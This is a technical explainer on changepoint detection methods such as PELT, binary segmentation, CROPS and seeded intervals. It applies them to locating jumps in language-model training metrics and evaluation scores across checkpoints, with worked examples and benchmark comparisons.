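Many programs accept the penalty as a plain number. The R function cpt.mean, for example, assumes that $\sigma = 1$. When $\sigma$ is not 1, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz describe two equivalent corrections, dividing the data by $\hat\sigma$ beforehand or multiplying the penalty by $\hat\sigma^2$.

An analyst who does neither can make opposite errors on the same data, depending on the units of the scores. Suppose there are 154 scores from a 1,000-question test, and the analyst sets the penalty to $2\log 154 \approx 10.1$. If the scores are percentages, $\sigma^2$ is about 2.5 and the penalty should be 25.2, so the analyst's penalty is too small and noise will produce false changepoints. If the scores are fractions between 0 and 1, $\sigma^2$ is 0.00025 and the penalty should be 0.0025, so the analyst's penalty is 4,000 times too large. The search would then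 miss even a jump of 50 percentage points in the middle of the run, whereas with the correct penalty it would find a jump there of less than one point.

One version of SIC avoids the problem by minimising $n\log(S_m/n) + 2m\log n$, where $S_m$ is the lowest residual sum of squares with $m$ changepoints. Changing the units adds the same constant to every candidate's score, so the chosen segmentation stays the same. But the method re-estimates the noise for each $m$, and it needs a cap on the number of changepoints because a perfect fit sends the logarithm to minus infinity.

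### The smallest jump the search can find

Suppose that a jump of size $\Delta$ separates two segments of $L$ values each. A single flat line through both would lie halfway between the two levels, at a distance of $\Delta/2$ from each. It would therefore add $2L(\Delta/2)^2 = L\Delta^2/2$ to the residual sum of squares. A changepoint removes this amount and costs $2\sigma^2\log n$, so the search reports it only if

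$$\Delta > 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{L}}.$$

For $n = 100$ and $L = 10$, the limit is $1.36\sigma$. On a 1,000-question test near 50% accuracy, that is about 2.1 percentage points if the choice of questions is the only source of noise. The next table gives the limit for a series of 154 checkpoints.

| Checkpoints on each side of the jump | Limit in units of $\sigma$ | 1,000 questions | 100 questions |
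|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.17 | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| 5 | 2.01 | 3.2 points | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 1.42 | 2.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 77 | 0.51 | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |

These figures are optimistic. The observed difference between the two averages is noisy, so the search finds a jump exactly at the limit only about half the time. With $n = 100$ and $L = 10$, a jump has to be roughly $2.1\sigma$, or 3.3 points, to be found about 95% of the time. The table also treats the errors at different checkpoints as independent, although the checkpoints are usually tested on the same questions.

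If the segments have different lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$, the reduction is $\Delta^2 L_1L_2/(L_1+L_2)$, which depends mostly on the shorter segment. A capability that appears three checkpoints before the end of a 154-checkpoint run has to raise the score by about 2.9 points on the 1,000-question test to be detected. A longer flat stretch before the jump would not lower this threshold. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the smallest detectable jump. Adding checkpoints throughout the run also reduces it, since $L$ grows much faster than $\log n$, but only to the extent that the noise in the new scores is independent.

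The limit also applies to temporary changes. Fitting a bump of $L$ values between two long flat stretches as its own segment reduces the residual sum of squares by about $L\Delta^2$ and needs two changepoints, which gives the same condition. With $L = 1$ and 143,000 losses, a single value more than $6.9\sigma$ from its neighbours becomes a separate segment. Normal noise almost never produces such a value, but a spike in the training loss easily can.

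### Trying every penalty

The standard penalty relies on assumptions that training metrics rarely meet, so it is worth checking how the segmentation changes with the penalty. Haynes and colleagues developed CROPS (Changepoints for a Range of Penalties), which finds every segmentation that is optimal for some penalty between a chosen minimum and maximum.

For a fixed number of changepoints $m$, the lowest total is $S_m + m\beta$. Plotted against $\beta$, this is a straight line with slope $m$, and the best segmentation at a given penalty belongs to whichever line is lowest there. CROPS first runs PELT at the two ends of the range. If the numbers of changepoints, $m_0$ and $m_1$, differ by more than one, it calculates where their lines cross,

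$$\beta_{\text{int}} = \frac{S_{m_1} - S_{m_0}}{m_0 - m_1},$$

and runs PELT at that penalty. If this gives a number in between, CROPS treats the two halves of the range in the same way. Otherwise, no other segmentation is optimal in that range and it stops.

In one example from the paper, the penalty ranges from 5.5, which gives 16 changepoints, to 11, which gives 7. These two segmentations have the same penalised cost at a penalty of about 7, where PELT finds 10 changepoints. Further runs at 6.2 and 8.2 find 13 and 8. Some numbers of changepoints never appear at any penalty, including 9, because going from 8 changepoints to 9 improves the fit less than going from 9 to 10. When the two ends of the range give different numbers of changepoints, $m_0$ and $m_1$, the search needs at most $m_0 - m_1 + 1$ runs, which is ten in this case. For simulated series of 20,000 values, CROPS was between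 10 and 100 times faster than segment neighbourhood search.

For the earlier series 0, 2, 3, 5, the lowest residual sums of squares with zero, one, two and three changepoints are 13, 4, 0.5 and 0. The best segmentation therefore has no changepoints when $\beta$ is above 9, one when $\beta$ is between 3.5 and 9, two when it is between 0.5 and 3.5, and three when it is below 0.5. The changepoint between 2 and 3 disappears when $\beta$ drops below 3.5 and returns when $\beta$ drops below 0.5, because every value is then its own segment.

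A changepoint that stays in place over a wide range of penalties is much more credible than one that appears and disappears as the penalty changes. In the eight-value jump series, the best segmentation has a changepoint after the fourth value for every penalty up to 0.98. In the eight-value drift series, it has one there for penalties between 0.055 and 0.32. Between 0.025 and 0.055 it has two changepoints, neither after the fourth value, and below 0.025 the one after the fourth value returns. Changepoints that move as the penalty changes suggest that the method is cutting a slope into steps. If a changepoint remains at a large penalty, one flat level fits the data badly. A very steep rise can also cause this, so it doesn't prove that the change was instantaneous.

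The bore-hole measurements show how much the choice can matter. With outliers removed and a penalty based on SIC, Haynes and colleagues got 218 segments from a cost that allows both the mean and the variance to change. They then plotted the cost against the number of segments and looked for an "elbow", the point after which more segments bring little improvement. Of the segmentations near the elbow, the one with 12 segments looked most sensible. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, using a cost for the mean alone, got 32 changepoints with the standard penalty and found an elbow at 11 changepoints, which also gives 12 segments. The agreement is encouraging, but they concede that a curve can have several elbows and that choosing one is subjective.

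### Learning the penalty from examples

Someone who has many similar series can instead learn the penalty, as *Penalty Learning for Changepoint Detection via Automatic Feature Extraction using RNN* (Nguyen and Hocking, 2025) describes. An expert labels a few regions in each series with the number of changes each should contain, usually zero or one. A program then finds the interval of penalties that agrees best with those labels. If the expert labels the eight-value jump series as containing exactly one change, any penalty from 0.01 to 0.98 agrees with that label.

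A model learns to predict the logarithm of the penalty from properties of the series. The training loss is zero for a prediction inside the interval and grows with the square of the distance for one outside it. The simplest model uses only the length of the series, while others use up to 365 hand-made features, such as averages and quantiles. Nguyen and Hocking replaced these features with a recurrent network that processes the raw series value by value. It generally gave more accurate changepoints than the older models on 20 benchmark datasets. *Linear time dynamic programming for the exact path of optimal models* (2020) reports more accurate predictions with exact intervals than with intervals from a grid of trial penalties on five labelled genomic datasets.

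Several of the benchmark datasets contain fewer than 50 series, so a group that trains many small models could label enough curves to learn a penalty. But the labeller would already have to know what a capability jump looks like. If they mark steep, gradual rises as jumps, the learned penalty will favour segmentations that place changepoints at such rises.

### Noise that shrinks during training

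The costs so far assume that $\sigma$ is constant, which is often wrong for a training loss. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first half of a run and 0.02 in the second. The difference-based estimate of $\sigma$ is then about 0.038. This makes the penalty about seven times too small for the first half, where the segmentation will include false changepoints, and about three and a half times too large for the second, where it will miss small jumps.

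Haynes and colleagues use a cost that gives each segment its own variance. For a segment of $L$ values whose mean squared distance from their average is $\hat v$, it is

$$C = L\,(\log \hat v + 1).$$

This cost is minus twice the log-likelihood, up to a constant, so the penalty no longer requires an estimate of $\sigma$. Each changepoint adds a mean, a variance and a position, which makes the SIC penalty $3\log n$. But a changepoint may now reflect only a change in the noise, perhaps because the batch size increased, so an analyst still has to check that the mean moved before calling it a jump.

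The logarithm also causes a problem when a segment contains only identical values. Then $\hat v$ is zero and the cost is minus infinity, so the search will always choose that segment. Two equal neighbouring values are enough, and a loss log rounded to three decimals contains many such pairs.

The noise in test scores varies with accuracy. On 1,000 questions, the sampling noise is 0.44 points at 2% accuracy and 1.58 points at 50%. One can transform the scores before segmentation to even out the variance, or use a cost that assumes no particular distribution. Haynes, Fearnhead and Eckley (2016), in *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection*, use a cost that compares the proportions of values below a series of thresholds, and PELT can minimise it exactly. In simulations with 11 jumps, the method recovered 92% of the changepoints when the noise was normal and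 79% when it had heavy tails.

### Spikes and short segments

Squared error is sensitive to outliers, because a value ten standard deviations from the mean contributes 100 times as much as a value one standard deviation away. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) compares it with losses that grow more slowly. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a distance $K$ and linear beyond it. The biweight loss is also quadratic up to $K$, but constant at $K^2$ beyond it.

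Suppose a log of 143,000 losses contains a single spike of $10\sigma$, and $K = 3\sigma$. Isolating the spike takes two changepoints, at a total penalty of $47.5\sigma^2$. Leaving it in a long flat segment adds $100\sigma^2$ to the cost with squared error and $51\sigma^2$ with the Huber loss, so the spike gets its own segment with either loss. With the biweight loss it adds only $9\sigma^2$, so the spike stays in the long segment. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that, in general, a sufficiently extreme value gets its own segment under any loss that grows without limit.

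A capped loss also sets a minimum segment length. Merging a segment of $L$ values into its neighbour raises the cost by at most $LK^2$ and removes one penalty, so no segment in the best solution can be shorter than $\beta/K^2$. In the example this is $23.7/9 \approx 2.6$, so a segment needs at least three values, and spikes of one or two values can't become segments. A longer disturbance still can if its values are similar, and a real but very brief change will be treated as outliers.

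Analysts can also set a minimum segment length directly, which is sensible with the variance cost. With squared error, this only partly protects against spikes, because a spike still raises the average of its segment. With a minimum of three values per segment, a single spike in the same loss log produces a false segment once it exceeds about $12\sigma$, instead of $6.9\sigma$.

The minimum segment length should be shorter than any real segment. When Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz required at least 200 values per segment in the bore-hole data, the search located the most prominent changes correctly but misplaced obvious changes nearby to keep them at least 200 values apart. When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, as in the Pythia schedule, the same minimum number of checkpoints also covers very different amounts of training.

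## Does exact segmentation beat greedy detection?

With the same cost function and penalty, exact segmentation always reaches a total penalized cost at least as low as greedy detection. The shape of the series determines whether a lower total also means better changepoints. The two searches usually agree on a metric that only rises. They differ most when a metric rises and later falls back, because the two changes can offset each other when a greedy search tests one split at a time.

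### Binary segmentation step by step

Binary segmentation, the standard greedy method, searches for one changepoint at a time. In 2012 Killick and colleagues called it arguably the most widely used changepoint search method.

1. Take the whole series, try every position where it could be split in two, and find the split with the lowest combined cost.
2. Keep that split, at position $\tau$, if it is worth the penalty, that is, if $C(1..\tau) + C(\tau+1..n) + \beta < C(1..n)$. Otherwise stop.
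3. Treat the two parts as separate series and repeat the first two steps on each, with the same $\beta$.

The search ends when no further split saves as much as the penalty. For changes in the mean, a split into parts of $L_1$ and $L_2$ values saves $\Delta^2L_1L_2/((L_1+L_2)\sigma^2)$, as before, but $\Delta$ is now the difference between the two parts' averages. Many authors use the square root of this saving instead. In *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024) call this square root the CUSUM statistic and keep a split if it reaches a threshold. When $\sigma = 1$, a threshold of $\sqrt\beta$ gives the same changepoints as a penalty of $\beta$.

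Binary segmentation keeps a split only if it lowers the same total that exact segmentation minimises. But it evaluates each split as if that part of the series had no other changepoints, and it never moves or removes a changepoint after adding it.

### Two changes that hide each other

In a series of five 0s, two 3s and five 0s, a single flat line has a mean of 0.5 and leaves a residual sum of squares of 15. Here $\sigma = 1$ and the penalty is $\beta = 2\log 12 \approx 4.97$. Binary segmentation tries all 11 splits. The best two, just before and just after the 3s, each reduce the residual sum of squares by only 2.14. A split between the 3s doesn't reduce it at all, because both halves have the same mean. Since 2.14 is less than the penalty, the search stops and reports no changepoints.

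| Changepoints | Residual sum of squares | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| After the fifth value | 12.86 | 4.97 | 17.83 |
| After the fifth and seventh values | 0 | 9.94 | 9.94 |

Exact segmentation finds the pair of changepoints because together they improve the fit by 15, which exceeds their penalty of 9.94. Binary segmentation, the greedy method, misses them because it adds one changepoint at a time, and the first would make the penalized total worse. The bump would have to be at least $4.57\sigma$ high for binary segmentation to find it, but only $2.44\sigma$ for exact segmentation.

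Statisticians call this masking, and it gets worse as the series gets longer. For a bump of $L$ values and height $h$ in the middle of a series of $n$ values, the correct pair of changepoints saves $h^2L(n-L)/(n\sigma^2)$. The best single split saves only $L/(n+L)$ of that, which is 2/14, or one seventh, in the example. Ross (2021), in *Nonparametric Detection of Multiple Location-Scale Change Points via Wild Binary Segmentation*, uses a test series of 1,000 values with a bump of 20 values in the middle, $2\sigma$ high. The correct pair saves 78, well above the two penalties of 13.8 each, but the best single split saves only 1.5.

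The next table gives the shortest bump that each search can find if the bump is $1\sigma$ high and in the middle of the series. The calculation uses the standard penalty and ignores the effect of noise on the averages.

| Length of the series | Binary segmentation | Exact segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 154 | 59 values | 24 values |
| 1,000 | 135 values | 29 values |
| 143,000 | 1,867 values | 48 values |

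The stopping rule is part of the problem. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz also describe a version of binary segmentation that keeps splitting regardless of the threshold, ranks the candidates by their CUSUM statistics, and then chooses how many to keep. This version succeeds on the 12-value series. After a split at the fifth value, a split at the seventh saves another 12.86, and the pair then has the lowest total. It is less reliable in a long noisy series because the best single split saves so little that noise can determine where the early splits fall, and the method has to keep them.

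### Metrics that only rise

Binary segmentation and exact segmentation give the same answer for four 0s, four 3s and four 6s, with the same $\sigma$ and $\beta$. A single flat line leaves a residual sum of squares of 72. Splitting after the fourth or the eighth value reduces this by 54, so binary segmentation can choose either. The part that still contains a jump has a residual sum of squares of 18, which a split at the jump reduces to zero. The search ends with changepoints after the fourth and eighth values and a total of 9.94.

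Jumps in the same direction make each other easier to detect. Suppose a noise-free metric never falls, and consider a jump of size $\Delta$ between two levels that last $L_1$ and $L_2$ values. Everything before the jump is at or below the lower level, and everything after it is at or above the higher one. The averages on the two sides therefore differ by at least $\Delta$, and each side is at least as long as the level next to the jump. Splitting there saves at least $\Delta^2L_1L_2/((L_1+L_2)\sigma^2)$. This same amount determines whether the jump is detectable when those two levels are the whole series. Binary segmentation therefore continues as long as any jump remains that would be detectable in such a two-level series.

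The two searches can still disagree when the levels are very short, as in the earlier series 0, 2, 3, 5. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, binary segmentation stops after the middle changepoint, at a total of 7, although the best pair has a total of 6.5. (A steady slope is an extreme case of this, with a new level at every value.)

The choice of search should make little difference for accuracy on a skill that a model learns once and keeps, but it can matter for a capability that the model gains and later loses. Suppose a model can do a task at only 10 of 154 checkpoints, in the middle of the run, and researchers test it with 1,000 questions at an accuracy near 50%. If question sampling is the only noise, the score has to rise by about 6.6 percentage points for binary segmentation to find the episode, but by only 2.3 points for exact segmentation.

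The episode's position matters too. If it begins after the tenth checkpoint, binary segmentation needs a rise of only about 2.4 points to detect it. A split at the episode's end then improves the fit a lot, because the ten checkpoints before the episode hardly dilute it. An analyst who uses binary segmentation could therefore find an early loss of capability and miss an equally large one halfway through the run.

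Masking can also be useful when the goal is to ignore brief spikes. In a flat log of 143,000 losses, a one-step spike in the middle has to exceed $1{,}800\sigma$ before binary segmentation gives it a segment of its own, compared with $6.9\sigma$ for exact segmentation. But masking is unreliable for this purpose, because once the search has cut the log into shorter parts, a spike near the end of a part is much easier to detect.

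### Searching in smaller intervals

The usual fix for masking is to look for single changepoints in many shorter intervals as well as in the whole series. In the 12-value example, the first seven values are five 0s and two 3s. The best split within that interval saves 12.86 because the interval excludes the zeros after the bump, which would reduce the saving.

Wild binary segmentation draws intervals at random and, as *Seeded Binary Segmentation* (Kovács, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes, finds the best split in each one. It keeps the split with the largest saving, provided that the saving passes the threshold. It then discards all intervals that contain this changepoint, so that it isn't detected again, and repeats the selection with the rest. The method works if, for each jump, at least one interval contains that jump and no other, with enough data on both sides. Nobody knows in advance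 how many intervals that takes, but a series with many changes needs more.

Seeded binary segmentation, which Kovács and colleagues introduced, replaces the random intervals with a fixed set. In its simplest form, the top layer is the whole series. The next layer has three intervals of half the length, which are positions 1–6, 4–9 and 7–12 in the 12-value series. The layer below has seven intervals of a quarter of the length, and so on. Interval 1–6 contains five 0s and one 3, so splitting it after position 5 saves 7.5. Splitting interval 7–12 after position 7 saves the same amount. Both savings are above the penalty of 4.97, so the method finds both edges of the bump.

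Narrowest-over-threshold detection instead selects each changepoint from the shortest interval whose best split passes the threshold, because a short interval is less likely to contain a second changepoint. In the same example, that interval could be positions 4–6, with the values 0, 0, 3 and a saving of 6. Kovács and colleagues warn that with this method, similar thresholds can give different numbers of changepoints in different places, and that a higher threshold sometimes gives more of them.

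These methods don't necessarily take less computation than exact segmentation. On a simulated series of 497 values with six jumps, Kovács and colleagues used 5,000 random intervals with a combined length of about 834,000, while their seeded intervals had a combined length of about 19,000. Optimal partitioning, even without pruning, would evaluate 123,753 segments. The seeded intervals located the jumps slightly less accurately than the random ones. Over 100 simulations with greedy selection, the largest location error averaged 15.8 positions with seeded intervals and 9.1 with random intervals.

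### What the theory says about accuracy

Kovács and colleagues state the best that any method can achieve in the basic model. Let $\delta$ be the smallest jump, $\lambda$ the length of the shortest segment, and 1 the variance of the noise. A method can find all the jumps in a long series only if

$$\delta^2\lambda \ge C_0\log n$$

for some constant $C_0$. When this holds, the best methods find the right number of changepoints with a probability that approaches 1, and they place a jump of size $\delta_i$ within a constant times $\log n/\delta_i^2$ positions of the truth. Seeded binary segmentation with narrowest-over-threshold selection reaches this standard.

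The earlier limit for exact segmentation has the same form, requiring $h^2L$ to exceed about $4\log n$ for a short bump. Binary segmentation requires $h^2L^2/n$ to exceed about $2\log n$, and the extra factor of $L/n$ comes from masking. Kovács and colleagues report errors in the original proof for wild binary segmentation and conclude that picking the largest saving first does not lead to optimal detection. In their simulations, however, this rule often did at least as well as narrowest-over-threshold selection.

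These results all concern the hardest cases, where segments may be short compared with the series. A training run is easier in one respect, because saving checkpoints more often adds values to every segment in the same proportion without adding jumps. The improvement in fit from the best split then grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty grows only as $\log n$, so binary segmentation eventually overcomes the masking. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz add that the location error need not grow with $n$ in this case, as with a single jump, and least squares is one of the methods that achieve this.

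Binary segmentation can need many more checkpoints than exact segmentation, though. Suppose a capability is present only during the middle tenth of a run and raises the score by $1\sigma$, with independent noise at each checkpoint. Exact segmentation needs about 245 checkpoints to find it, and binary segmentation needs about 1,840, which few runs have.

### The 2012 trials of PELT

Killick and colleagues introduced PELT and compared it with binary segmentation on simulated series whose variance changed while the mean stayed at zero. Each segment's variance was drawn at random, mostly between one tenth and ten. They simulated 1,000 series at each of nine lengths from 100 to 50,000 values, with one changepoint per hundred values and at least 30 values between changepoints. Both methods used the same cost function and, except in tests that varied the penalty, the SIC penalty.

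PELT did better, and its lead grew with the length of the series. At 50,000 values, its segmentations had a cost more than 1,000 lower on average, which is a little over 2 for each of the 500 changepoints in these series. PELT also estimated the variances more accurately. A changepoint counted as found if the method placed one within 10 positions of it. At the same proportion of false changepoints, PELT found more of the true ones, and the gap widened from 500 values to 5,000 and 50,000. Other tolerances gave similar results.

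Killick and colleagues also ran trials with only two changepoints, however long the series. In these trials, the difference between exact and greedy segmentation in the accuracy of the estimated variances was negligible. This result is more relevant to training runs, where jumps are likely to be rare. They point out that the number of changepoints need not grow when data cover a fixed period at a higher frequency, as happens when the loss of the same run is logged more often.

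Their real example, hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from January 2005 to September 2012, had many changes in alternating directions because stormy winters alternate with calm summers. They took the differences between neighbouring values and looked for changes in variance. PELT reported 17 changepoints, while binary segmentation reported 6, with none between 2008 and 2012. Binary segmentation still didn't separate the seasons properly when they made it continue until it also had 17, so the problem wasn't just that its penalty was too strict. The true changepoints are unknown and the researchers judged the result by eye, but missing every change of season for about four years is a clear failure. Masking would produce this failure, since alternating winters and summers cancel much of the contrast that a single split could detect.

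### Tests on series that people annotated

Simulations favour methods whose assumptions match the simulated data. To avoid this, van den Burg and Williams collected 37 real series for *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020), including oil prices, river flow and airport passenger numbers. Five data scientists or machine learning researchers marked the abrupt changes in each series without being told what it measured. Van den Burg and Williams then used these annotations to score 13 methods and a baseline that never reports a changepoint.

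One of the scores was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported changepoints that match an annotation) and recall (the share of annotated changepoints that the method found). A reported changepoint counted as a match if it was within five positions of an annotated one. Van den Burg and Williams ran each method with its default settings and then with many others, keeping the best score for each series. These tuned scores are upper limits, because an analyst wouldn't have annotations to choose the settings with. The table gives results for series with a single variable.

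| Method | Search | F1, default | F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | Greedy | 0.698 | 0.873 |
| PELT | Exact | 0.674 | 0.864 |
| Segment neighbourhood search | Exact | 0.635 | 0.875 |
| PELT with a nonparametric cost | Exact | 0.586 | 0.845 |
| FPOP with an outlier-resistant cost | Exact | 0.476 | 0.870 |
| Wild binary segmentation | Random intervals | 0.365 | 0.482 |
| No changepoints reported | None | 0.645 | 0.645 |

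Binary segmentation scored highest with default settings, but no method was significantly better than reporting no changepoints. After tuning, binary segmentation and both standard exact methods scored almost the same.

The default scores are poor evidence that greedy search is better. Binary segmentation, PELT and segment neighbourhood search used the same cost and modified BIC penalty, but binary segmentation and segment neighbourhood search were limited to five changepoints, while PELT had no limit. PELT and segment neighbourhood search are both exact and should agree when nothing else differs, but their scores were 0.039 apart, more than the 0.024 between PELT and binary segmentation.

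Van den Burg and Williams also scored how well the reported segments overlapped the annotated ones. With default settings, binary segmentation averaged 0.672 and PELT averaged 0.652. The two had identical scores on 17 of the 32 series, and without one series of 991 weekly measles figures, PELT would have been ahead by about 0.003. The annotators marked almost no changes in the measles series. Binary segmentation scored 0.951 on it, the same as the baseline that reports no changes, while PELT scored 0.213. If binary segmentation missed the outbreaks because their rises and falls cancelled out, its higher average is a result of masking.

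Wild binary segmentation did far worse than binary segmentation, the simpler method it was meant to improve. Its tuned score was low partly because its settings left little room for tuning. A likely reason for its low default score is that real series contain many short fluctuations, which the method picks up when it searches thousands of small intervals.

### A benchmark from 2026

A much larger benchmark also favours binary segmentation. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on 1,500 series that track the performance of three large software systems from version to version. Fourteen experts annotated the series. Binary segmentation had the best overall F1 score, both with default settings and after tuning. With default settings, segment neighbourhood search had a precision of only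 27% on one of the three systems, but after tuning its overall F1 score reached 0.97, comparable to binary segmentation's.

Like a training metric, many of these series contain only a few lasting shifts. On data from GraalVM, a system for running programs, the best method reports at most one changepoint. Masking can hardly occur in such series, so exact search has little opportunity to do better than greedy detection.

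The annotations are uncertain. At least two experts agreed on 3,286 changepoints, but at least five agreed on only 618. A small difference between two methods can therefore depend on whose annotations count as correct.

### Search, cost and tuning

Truong and colleagues divide every changepoint detection method into a cost function, a search method and a constraint on the number of changes, such as a penalty. Most comparisons between named methods change more than one of these. The few that keep some of them fixed suggest that the search method matters less than the cost function or the constraint.

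With default settings, switching from PELT to binary segmentation changed the F1 score in van den Burg and Williams's benchmark by 0.024. Tuning had a larger effect, raising PELT's score by 0.190 and binary segmentation's by 0.175. They tuned both the cost function and the penalty, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Costa and colleagues found a similar effect, with the average F1 score over all methods rising from 0.70 to 0.90. Most of that increase came from fewer false changepoints.

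Ross isolated the effect of the penalty by running PELT with two different penalties and the same nonparametric cost function. With the default penalty, PELT reported at least one changepoint in about 40% of series that had none. He then simulated 10,000 series without changes and chose the smallest penalty that kept false alarms to about 5%. With this penalty, PELT gave false alarms in about 4% of new series without changes. On the 1,000-value series with the short bump and normally distributed noise, the new penalty reduced the average error in the number of changepoints from 1.08 to 0.03.

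The stricter penalty also made PELT miss real jumps in a series with 13 jumps, many of them close together, which raised its error from 0.99 to 2.61. Ross's method, which uses random intervals and the ranks of the values, had a similar false alarm rate. Its error was 1.26 on the series with 13 jumps and 0.13 on the bump. Neither search was better on every series, and the two methods also measured change differently.

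The cost function determines which kinds of change a method can find. An exact search for changes in the mean, for example, is not designed to find a change in variance. *SCAN* (Prabashwara, Menéndez and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about both exact and approximate methods. Its method compares neighbouring windows instead of minimising a total cost over the whole series, and sets thresholds by resampling in a way that allows for correlated noise. In the paper's simulations, it generally scored higher than its competitors, which included PELT, FPOP and binary segmentation, particularly when the noise was correlated. The result comes from the method's inventors, but it shows that a method without an exact search can outperform exact methods if its threshold suits the noise.

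Exact segmentation is still the sensible default for a checkpoint series, because it rules out masking as the reason for finding no changepoints. Binary segmentation is worth running alongside it with the same cost function and penalty. If exact segmentation reports a pair of changepoints that binary segmentation misses, the metric has probably moved away from its level and come back. The analyst can then check the scores between the two changepoints to see whether the model briefly gained or lost a capability, or whether one or two odd checkpoints produced the pair.

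## How precisely can the training step of a jump be known?

A search gives a position for each jump it finds, but noise near the jump can shift that position. An analyst then has to convert the position into a training step, and the result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are.

### How far off the position can be

Suppose that a metric rises by $\Delta$ after position $\tau$, that the analyst knows both levels, and that the noise is independent and normal. Compare the true changepoint with a rival $k$ positions later. Both give every value the same fitted mean, except for the $k$ values between them. These belong to the new level, but the rival assigns them to the old one. The rival's residual sum of squares minus the true changepoint's is therefore

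$$\sum_{i=\tau+1}^{\tau+k}\bigl[(\Delta+\epsilon_i)^2-\epsilon_i^2\bigr]=k\Delta^2+2\Delta\sum_{i=\tau+1}^{\tau+k}\epsilon_i.$$

The rival fits better only if this difference is negative, which requires the $k$ noise terms to add up to less than $-k\Delta/2$. Their sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt k$, so the probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\Delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. By symmetry, a rival $k$ positions too early has the same chance. For a jump of $\Delta=\sigma$, the chance is 16% at four positions and still 6% at ten. For $\Delta=2\sigma$ it is only 2% at four positions.

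These figures are for comparing the true position with one other position at a time, whereas a search picks the best of all positions. Fotopoulos, Jandhyala and Khapalova (2010), in *Exact asymptotic distribution of change-point mle for change in the mean*, derived the distribution of the chosen position in a long series. By their formula, the search finds the exact position 28% of the time when $\Delta=\sigma$ and 64% when $\Delta=2\sigma$. It comes within one position about half the time for the smaller jump and more than 85% of the time for the larger one.

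In practice the analyst has to estimate the two levels, but this has little effect unless the series is short or the jump is small. In simulations with 100 values and a jump in the middle, estimating the levels changed the probability of any outcome by at most about four percentage points for $\Delta=\sigma$, and by less than one for $\Delta=2\sigma$.

Fotopoulos and colleagues also applied the formula to 40 years of water flow in a German creek, where the level changed by about $1.5\sigma$ around 1964. When they treated the estimated size of the jump as exact, the confidence level for the interval from 1960 to 1968 was about 95%. It was 90% in simulations that accounted for the error in that estimate. The interval covers nine years, and nine neighbouring checkpoints in the regular part of the Pythia schedule would span 8,000 steps.

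The formula depends on $k$ only through $\sqrt k\,\Delta/\sigma$, so a jump half as large has a location error about four times as large. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) proves that, for any method, the width of a reliable confidence interval for a single jump must grow in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$ as the jump gets smaller.

The estimated $\Delta$ also tends to be too large, because a search is more likely to report a jump when noise has exaggerated it. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated series of 100 values with a jump of $0.5\sigma$, which the test found only about half the time. The estimated jump was 62% too large on average. Using such an estimate in the formula would understate the location error by a factor of about 2.6.

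### Why only nearby data help

The calculation uses only the values between the two candidate positions, which is why the estimated jump positions in the earlier simulations were no more accurate for longer series than for shorter ones. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz add that no method is guaranteed to find the exact position, however long the series, unless the noise shrinks or the jump grows.

The error in training steps is the error in checkpoint positions times the number of steps between checkpoints. An analyst can reduce either factor. Making checkpoints four times as dense around the jump leaves the error at about the same number of positions, but each position covers a quarter as many steps. Asking four times as many questions at the existing checkpoints halves the sampling noise, which reduces the error to about a quarter as many positions. Both options require the same number of answers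 from the model, and they help about equally as long as the noise in the new scores is independent. Asking more questions stops helping once the error is below one position, because the jump could still be anywhere between two checkpoints.

The gap between the checkpoints before and after a jump can be wide. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested when language models learn to copy repeated random sequences. The first-generation OLMo model was below the threshold for this capability at 8 billion tokens and had crossed it by 12 billion. For the second generation, the corresponding checkpoints were at 1 billion and 21 billion tokens. No analysis of those scores could locate the change more precisely within either interval.

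Sometimes the change is over before the first checkpoint. The original OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the earliest comes after about 4 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have probably already formed. For this reason, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports on models trained from scratch, with 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens, spaced one million tokens apart early on and 100 million apart at the end.

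### Checkpoints that double in spacing

Researchers often evaluate checkpoints at steps that roughly double. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, uses a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 512,000. If a score jumps just after step 32,000, an estimate one position too late gives step 64,000, and one position too early gives step 16,000. An error of four positions changes the step by a factor of 16. Even for a jump of $2\sigma$, the estimate would be wrong by at least a factor of two about 36% of the time. The spacing is wider in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which applies changepoint detection to checkpoints that begin at steps 100, 350 and 1,250, so an error of one position there changes the step by a factor of about 3.5.

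Such a schedule is reasonable for a first look, since models change fastest early in training, but it is poorly suited to identifying what data the model saw just before the jump. Many runs, however, have more checkpoints than anyone has evaluated. *OLMo-3-7B* has one about every 4 billion tokens, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 17 of them. Two consecutive checkpoints in that selection are at 415 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens, with nearly 200 unused checkpoints in between.

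An analyst can therefore locate the jump roughly and then evaluate more checkpoints around it. Lu, Banerjee and Michailidis (2017), in *Intelligent Sampling and Inference for Multiple Change Points*, analyse this approach for series too long to process in full. For a single jump, they take about $\sqrt N$ evenly spaced values out of $N$ and estimate the changepoint and the two levels. They then use all the remaining values near that estimate and choose the position where the two levels fit best. For long series, this estimate is almost as precise as one from all $N$ values. The spacing in the second stage determines the precision (*Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling*, 2009).

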